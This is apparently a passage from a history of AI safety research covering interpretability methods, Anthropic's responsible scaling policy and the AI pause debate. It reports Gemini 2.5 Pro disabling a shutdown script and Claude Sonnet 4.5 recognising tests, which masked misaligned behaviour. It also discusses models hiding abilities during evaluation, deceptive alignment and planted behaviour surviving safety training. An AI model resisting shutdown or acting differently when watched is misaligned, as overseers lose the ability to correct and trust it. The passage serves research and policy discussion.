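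Greenblatt's distinction has held up well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025 by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This exposed behaviour that the tests had missed, so Segerie's claim that people would do better without interpretability was too strong. But this kind of steering did not require a list of features or an account of the model's circuits.

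In another case from the same team, Segerie's advice worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. It always complied once it was told in the prompt that shutdown took priority.

None of Ngo, Shah or Greenblatt gave an example of interpretability predicting a new ability before behavioural tests revealed it, so that part of Segerie's case stands. His argument about capabilities is weaker. As Shah pointed out, almost any technique for building aligned models can also make models more useful, so the argument counts against most alignment research, not only interpretability. It makes more sense as part of a case for a long pause, which Segerie favoured. The worry about false understanding is stronger, and later tests of sparse autoencoders support it.

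### Sparse autoencoders since 2023

Researchers soon trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them and then made them a lower priority. The team had expected a classifier built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on Sonnet 4.5 they did not beat ordinary steering. They were more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. They helped researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model, and showed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

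The team concluded that it had spent too long improving reconstruction without knowing how useful the improvements were. It now recommends a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start with a task that stands in for a real safety problem and try simple methods such as prompting and steering before complicated ones. On the Alignment Forum, Ngo repeated his 2023 objection that researchers can rarely identify the benefits of the most important breakthroughs in advance. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of the field, thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. The team agreed that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

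A more basic doubt is whether autoencoders find a model's real features at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four leading designs all explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. A search through an autoencoder's features could therefore miss a deceptive feature that the model rarely uses.

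Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. This is a tougher comparison than the one in 2023, which used untrained random directions. But it is not entirely random, because in the version that came closest to normal autoencoders on reconstruction, training could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning.

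Other methods have the same weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

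### Are neurons mixed after all?

Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve a problem with neurons, and in 2026 several groups questioned whether the problem was as bad as it had seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, so the circuit was as compact as one built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller and avoided the reconstruction errors that autoencoders introduce.

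Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had helped establish the older view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. He now says they misread it, because no later part of the network reads the combination back out. He also started the OpenAI project that produced the scoring method Cunningham used. In 2023 that method rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

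Cammarata attributes the low figure to weak tools and older models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, his group estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose function gradually extends to related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included.

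Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with predictions from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Their test is similar to the one Greenblatt proposed in 2023, but it covers one neuron at a time and only its strongest activations.

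The same paper found that switching off the weakest 92% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, raised its loss by only 2.9%. In a reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining what a large model does on a single token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of them.

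In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it suggests that researchers had been looking at only half of what a neuron does.

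Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had trained into a model. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better.

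## Anthropic's scaling policy and the AI pause debate

In 2023 nobody could look inside a powerful model and show that it was safe, so governments and companies had to decide what developers should do without such proof. On 21 July seven AI companies promised at the White House to have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and to protect the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. The commitments were voluntary and did not specify when a company would stop training. The British government had set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI and was planning a safety summit for November. Zvi Mowshowitz encouraged LessWrong readers to consider joining the taskforce. On the EA Forum, the policy researcher David Manheim hoped countries would announce firm restrictions at the summit, but thought they were not on track to do so.

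Rules of this kind depend on people knowing what models can do. On 31 July, Paul Christiano argued on the Alignment Forum that researchers should publish what they learn about the abilities and limits of language models, including agents (models set up to carry out tasks in many steps). The main objection is that such information attracts investment and shows developers what to build next. Christiano accepted this drawback but thought the benefit to policymakers and safety researchers was larger. He also doubted that faster progress on agents would do much harm, because people can read the steps an agent writes down and because neglecting agents now would leave room for a more sudden jump later. This argument is weaker if the written steps do not show how the model reaches its decisions.

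### Anthropic's Safety Levels

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September. ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested models for dangerous abilities, helped write it. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training whenever its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI had set a four-year goal for Superalignment but had not promised to stop if it failed.

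The policy covered catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

| Level | What the model can do | Security needed to train and store it | Conditions for using or releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
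| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as bioweapons information too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves, and regular tests for ASL-3 abilities | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive unaided | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can do so only at significant expense | World-class experts try to get dangerous help from the model and fail; Anthropic monitors its own staff's use too |
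| ASL-4 | No definition yet | No definition yet | No definition yet |

Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2. A model's level depended on its underlying abilities, not on whether it refused harmful requests, because someone who stole the model could probably train away its refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. The expert red-teaming before release, by contrast, tested the model with its safeguards on.

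Anthropic measured the increase in risk against search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left other companies' chatbots out of the comparison, so that a rival's release of a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same.

For autonomy, the policy listed five sample tasks that would take an expert between two and eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the policy's warning. The test is sensitive because a model that succeeds on only 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of passing it (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

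Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any model past the ASL-3 threshold. It tentatively guessed that an ASL-4 model might be able to survive in the real world indefinitely, or greatly help a malicious AI project. It expected to need a positive case that such a model would not undermine Anthropic's safety measures, which would require advances in interpretability and alignment. It also warned that a misaligned model at this level might hide its abilities during tests.

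Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect. It also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe with AI.

### A training run under the policy

The policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months and whenever effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more hardware, so doubling the hardware and making training twice as efficient is a fourfold increase.

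Suppose the last model Anthropic tested used 1 unit of effective compute and was well below ASL-3. Its successor will reach 20 units after ten weeks, before a three-monthly test is due, so Anthropic tests it only at each fourfold increase in effective compute, at 4 units and at 16. At 4 units the model passes one of the five autonomy tasks, and training continues. At 5 units it becomes able to pass three, but nobody notices until the test at 16.

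Anthropic allowed for this delay by trying to set the alarm at one-sixth of the level of real danger. In this example the danger level is 5 × 6 = 30 units, so the model is still below it. In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level just after a test, and Anthropic finds out when effective compute is nearly four times higher. That leaves a margin of 6/4, or 1.5 times, for any training that continues during the tests.

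If the ASL-3 security measures are ready and Anthropic has defined ASL-4, it can switch the measures on and continue. If the security is not ready, it must pause and investigate. There are three possible outcomes:

- The alarm was too sensitive and the model is not close to ASL-3. Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes training.
- The model is close to ASL-3. Training stays paused until the security is in place.
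- The model is already past ASL-3. Anthropic locks down the weights, and senior executives consider deleting them.

The sixfold buffer was a target that nobody had measured. Anthropic admitted that it could not put an upper limit on what a model can do, and a better prompting technique might reveal abilities that the tests had missed. The company would also decide whether its own warning tests had been too sensitive, with a large investment depending on the answer.

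### The response to the policy

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, posted the announcement on the Alignment Forum. Anthropic wrote that it hoped other labs would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top", since companies under such policies would have to solve safety problems before scaling further. Anthropic made the same point to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

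One commenter objected to defining early self-replication ability as a 50% score on Anthropic's own tasks. If the tests failed to bring out an ability the model had, the model would by definition not be ASL-3. The commenter wanted Anthropic to define the ability separately from the tests and treat the results as evidence of it.

Others asked about the Trust, which was due to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board had chosen the first trustees, who included Christiano. One reader was surprised at how many of them had ties to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Its former co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. A more critical commenter wrote in 2024 that the Trust had appointed one of the five directors, although it could have appointed three, and that it had shrunk to three trustees, none with technical expertise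 in AI. The commenter did not expect Anthropic to pause in practice and thought it had misled the safety community by suggesting that it would.

ARC Evals published a general account of RSPs a week after Anthropic's policy. It thought a good RSP should specify which abilities would be too dangerous, what protections the developer has, how the developer will test for warning signs, what it will do if it finds them, and how outsiders can check. ARC Evals thought this should appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because if the tests are accurate, development stops when danger appears and otherwise continues. Much of the later argument was about whether the tests would be accurate.

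### Four kinds of pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but it did not produce a pause. In September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about an AI pause on the EA Forum. The first posts appeared three days before Anthropic's policy took effect.

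The participants often meant different things by a pause. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summed up the debate in October, separated four proposals:

- **A simple pause** starts now and lasts for a fixed time, such as six months. None of the participants defended this, although many had signed the letter.
- **A surgical pause** starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the leading developers' head start. If China is two years behind, the West can stop for slightly less than two years.
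- **A regulatory pause** lasts until governments have an agency that can approve or reject new models.
- **A total stop** has no planned end, because its supporters think that sufficiently capable AI could fool a regulator or escape during testing.

Anthropic's policy was closest to a surgical pause, with tests to decide the timing.

Manheim wanted a regulatory pause that exempted existing systems and academic research on them. Governments would ban some future models, require approval for others and let anyone release the rest. He opposed an immediate temporary pause because nobody could monitor it and there were no criteria for ending it. Instead he wanted countries to register models larger than GPT-3 and enforce existing laws against AI misuse. He also wanted them to pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator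 had not reviewed.

### What the participants disagreed about

Nora Belrose rejected all four proposals in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment improves through trial and error on real systems, and that a pause would limit researchers to models like GPT-4, which she considered well aligned already. She pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and produced theories she thought were mostly unproductive.

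Belrose was also optimistic because developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She thought training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not improve the model's ratings. Commenters replied that training a model to behave well could produce deceptive alignment, in which case good behaviour would be little evidence of safety. A 2024 Anthropic experiment gave the commenters some support, as safety training failed to remove behaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

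Belrose's other main worry was that when a pause ended, AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. Most proposals would stop the training of larger models but not the development of faster chips. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all of that at once when the pause ended. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. It is a strong objection to a long pause that ends abruptly, but a much weaker one to a six-month pause, during which performance per dollar would grow by about 15%.

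Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could also become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe and because the overhang makes restarting more dangerous each year.

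Barnett also thought a long pause would need a global police state. If a ban on chips made computing power 11 times as expensive, and prices then kept halving every two to three years, as they have historically, the increase would be gone within seven to ten years. Enforcement would then have to reach far more people. Alexander thought fears of world dictatorship were misplaced, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them. But that is also a reason to doubt that a long pause would work.

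Rob Bensinger, who wanted a pause lasting decades, replied to Manheim in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023). He agreed with most of Manheim's post but thought a short voluntary pause was also worthwhile because it would give governments more time to act. He didn't share the common worry that such a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. He thought even a careful developer could not safely use a superintelligence to stop others from building one, so the outcome would be about equally bad whoever built it first.

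Manheim replied in the comments that, for example, a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of steady progress would be better than a 10% chance after a two-year pause and 18 months of rapid progress, even though the pause adds six months. Bensinger thought the chance of success within three years was negligible either way, so he would take the extra months. Manheim found such confidence hard to justify.

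Holly Elmore supported an indefinite global pause and wanted campaigners to take the case to the public. She argued that people would understand the message "pause AI", and that it would put the burden on companies to prove their products were safe. She conceded that an overhang could in principle make a pause too dangerous, and suggested raising the limit on computing power on a schedule. In an August 2023 poll, 58% of American adults supported a six-month pause, but this is weak evidence of support for an indefinite one, because a six-month halt would affect most voters little. Alexander expected support for a ban to fade once it affected people's laptops.

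Manheim concluded afterwards that the participants disagreed much more about their predictions than their values. Those who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought the pessimists would in most cases accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

### "Pauses done right"

In an October post on the Alignment Forum, Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask labs and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He also argued that companies would find it easier to give up possible future profits than current ones, and that once most labs had made such commitments, governments could impose them on the rest.

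Hubinger thought that researchers could already test reliably for dangerous abilities, provided they trained the model to do its best on the test, but could not yet test whether a capable model would choose to do harm. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for that second test and to block further scaling until interpretability could fill it. One commenter feared that demanding something concrete would lead people to measure whatever was easy and feel safer than they should. Hubinger replied that every plan for success relies on solving some unsolved problem, and that he had said clearly which one his relied on. This answers the charge that he hid the gap, but labs under commercial pressure might still fill it with a poor test.

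Simeon Campos, who founded SaferAI, called RSPs risk management done wrong in a LessWrong post later that month. He argued that companies in established industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then estimate how likely and severe each accident would be. Anthropic had done neither. It promised that non-state attackers would be "unlikely" to steal an ASL-3 model, without giving a probability or time period, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise. Campos also thought the name made continued scaling sound responsible before anyone had shown that it was.

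Some of the policy's supporters did not see it as a substitute for a pause. Christiano said voluntary RSPs could not replace regulation and international agreement. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would support a global pause if everyone shared his views, but was unsure about a partial one. The EA Forum post disclosed his ties to Anthropic through marriage and a financial interest.

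### The commitment to pause since 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready, so the release did not test whether Anthropic would accept a long delay.

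Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Manheim had made a similar argument against unilateral pauses in 2023. But Anthropic's first policy had ruled out using rivals' behaviour as an excuse, and the company acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

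Some commitments remain. Anthropic promises to follow certain recommendations if it can be confident that its main competitors are doing so too, and it must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The change supports the 2024 commenter's doubts about the promise to pause, and shows how much Hubinger's plan depended on governments making such promises binding before competition weakened them.

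One threshold in version 3.0, from February 2026, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic singled out AI research partly because faster progress there could make the policy's other threats develop very quickly. In 2023 it had guessed that a model that could massively speed up AI development might be ASL-4, which would have required a pause if the safeguards were missing. Version 3.0 instead calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of internal AI development and an external review of the risk report.

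Some supporters of a pause have turned to protests. Elmore founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI and spoke at a Stop the AI Race protest, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.
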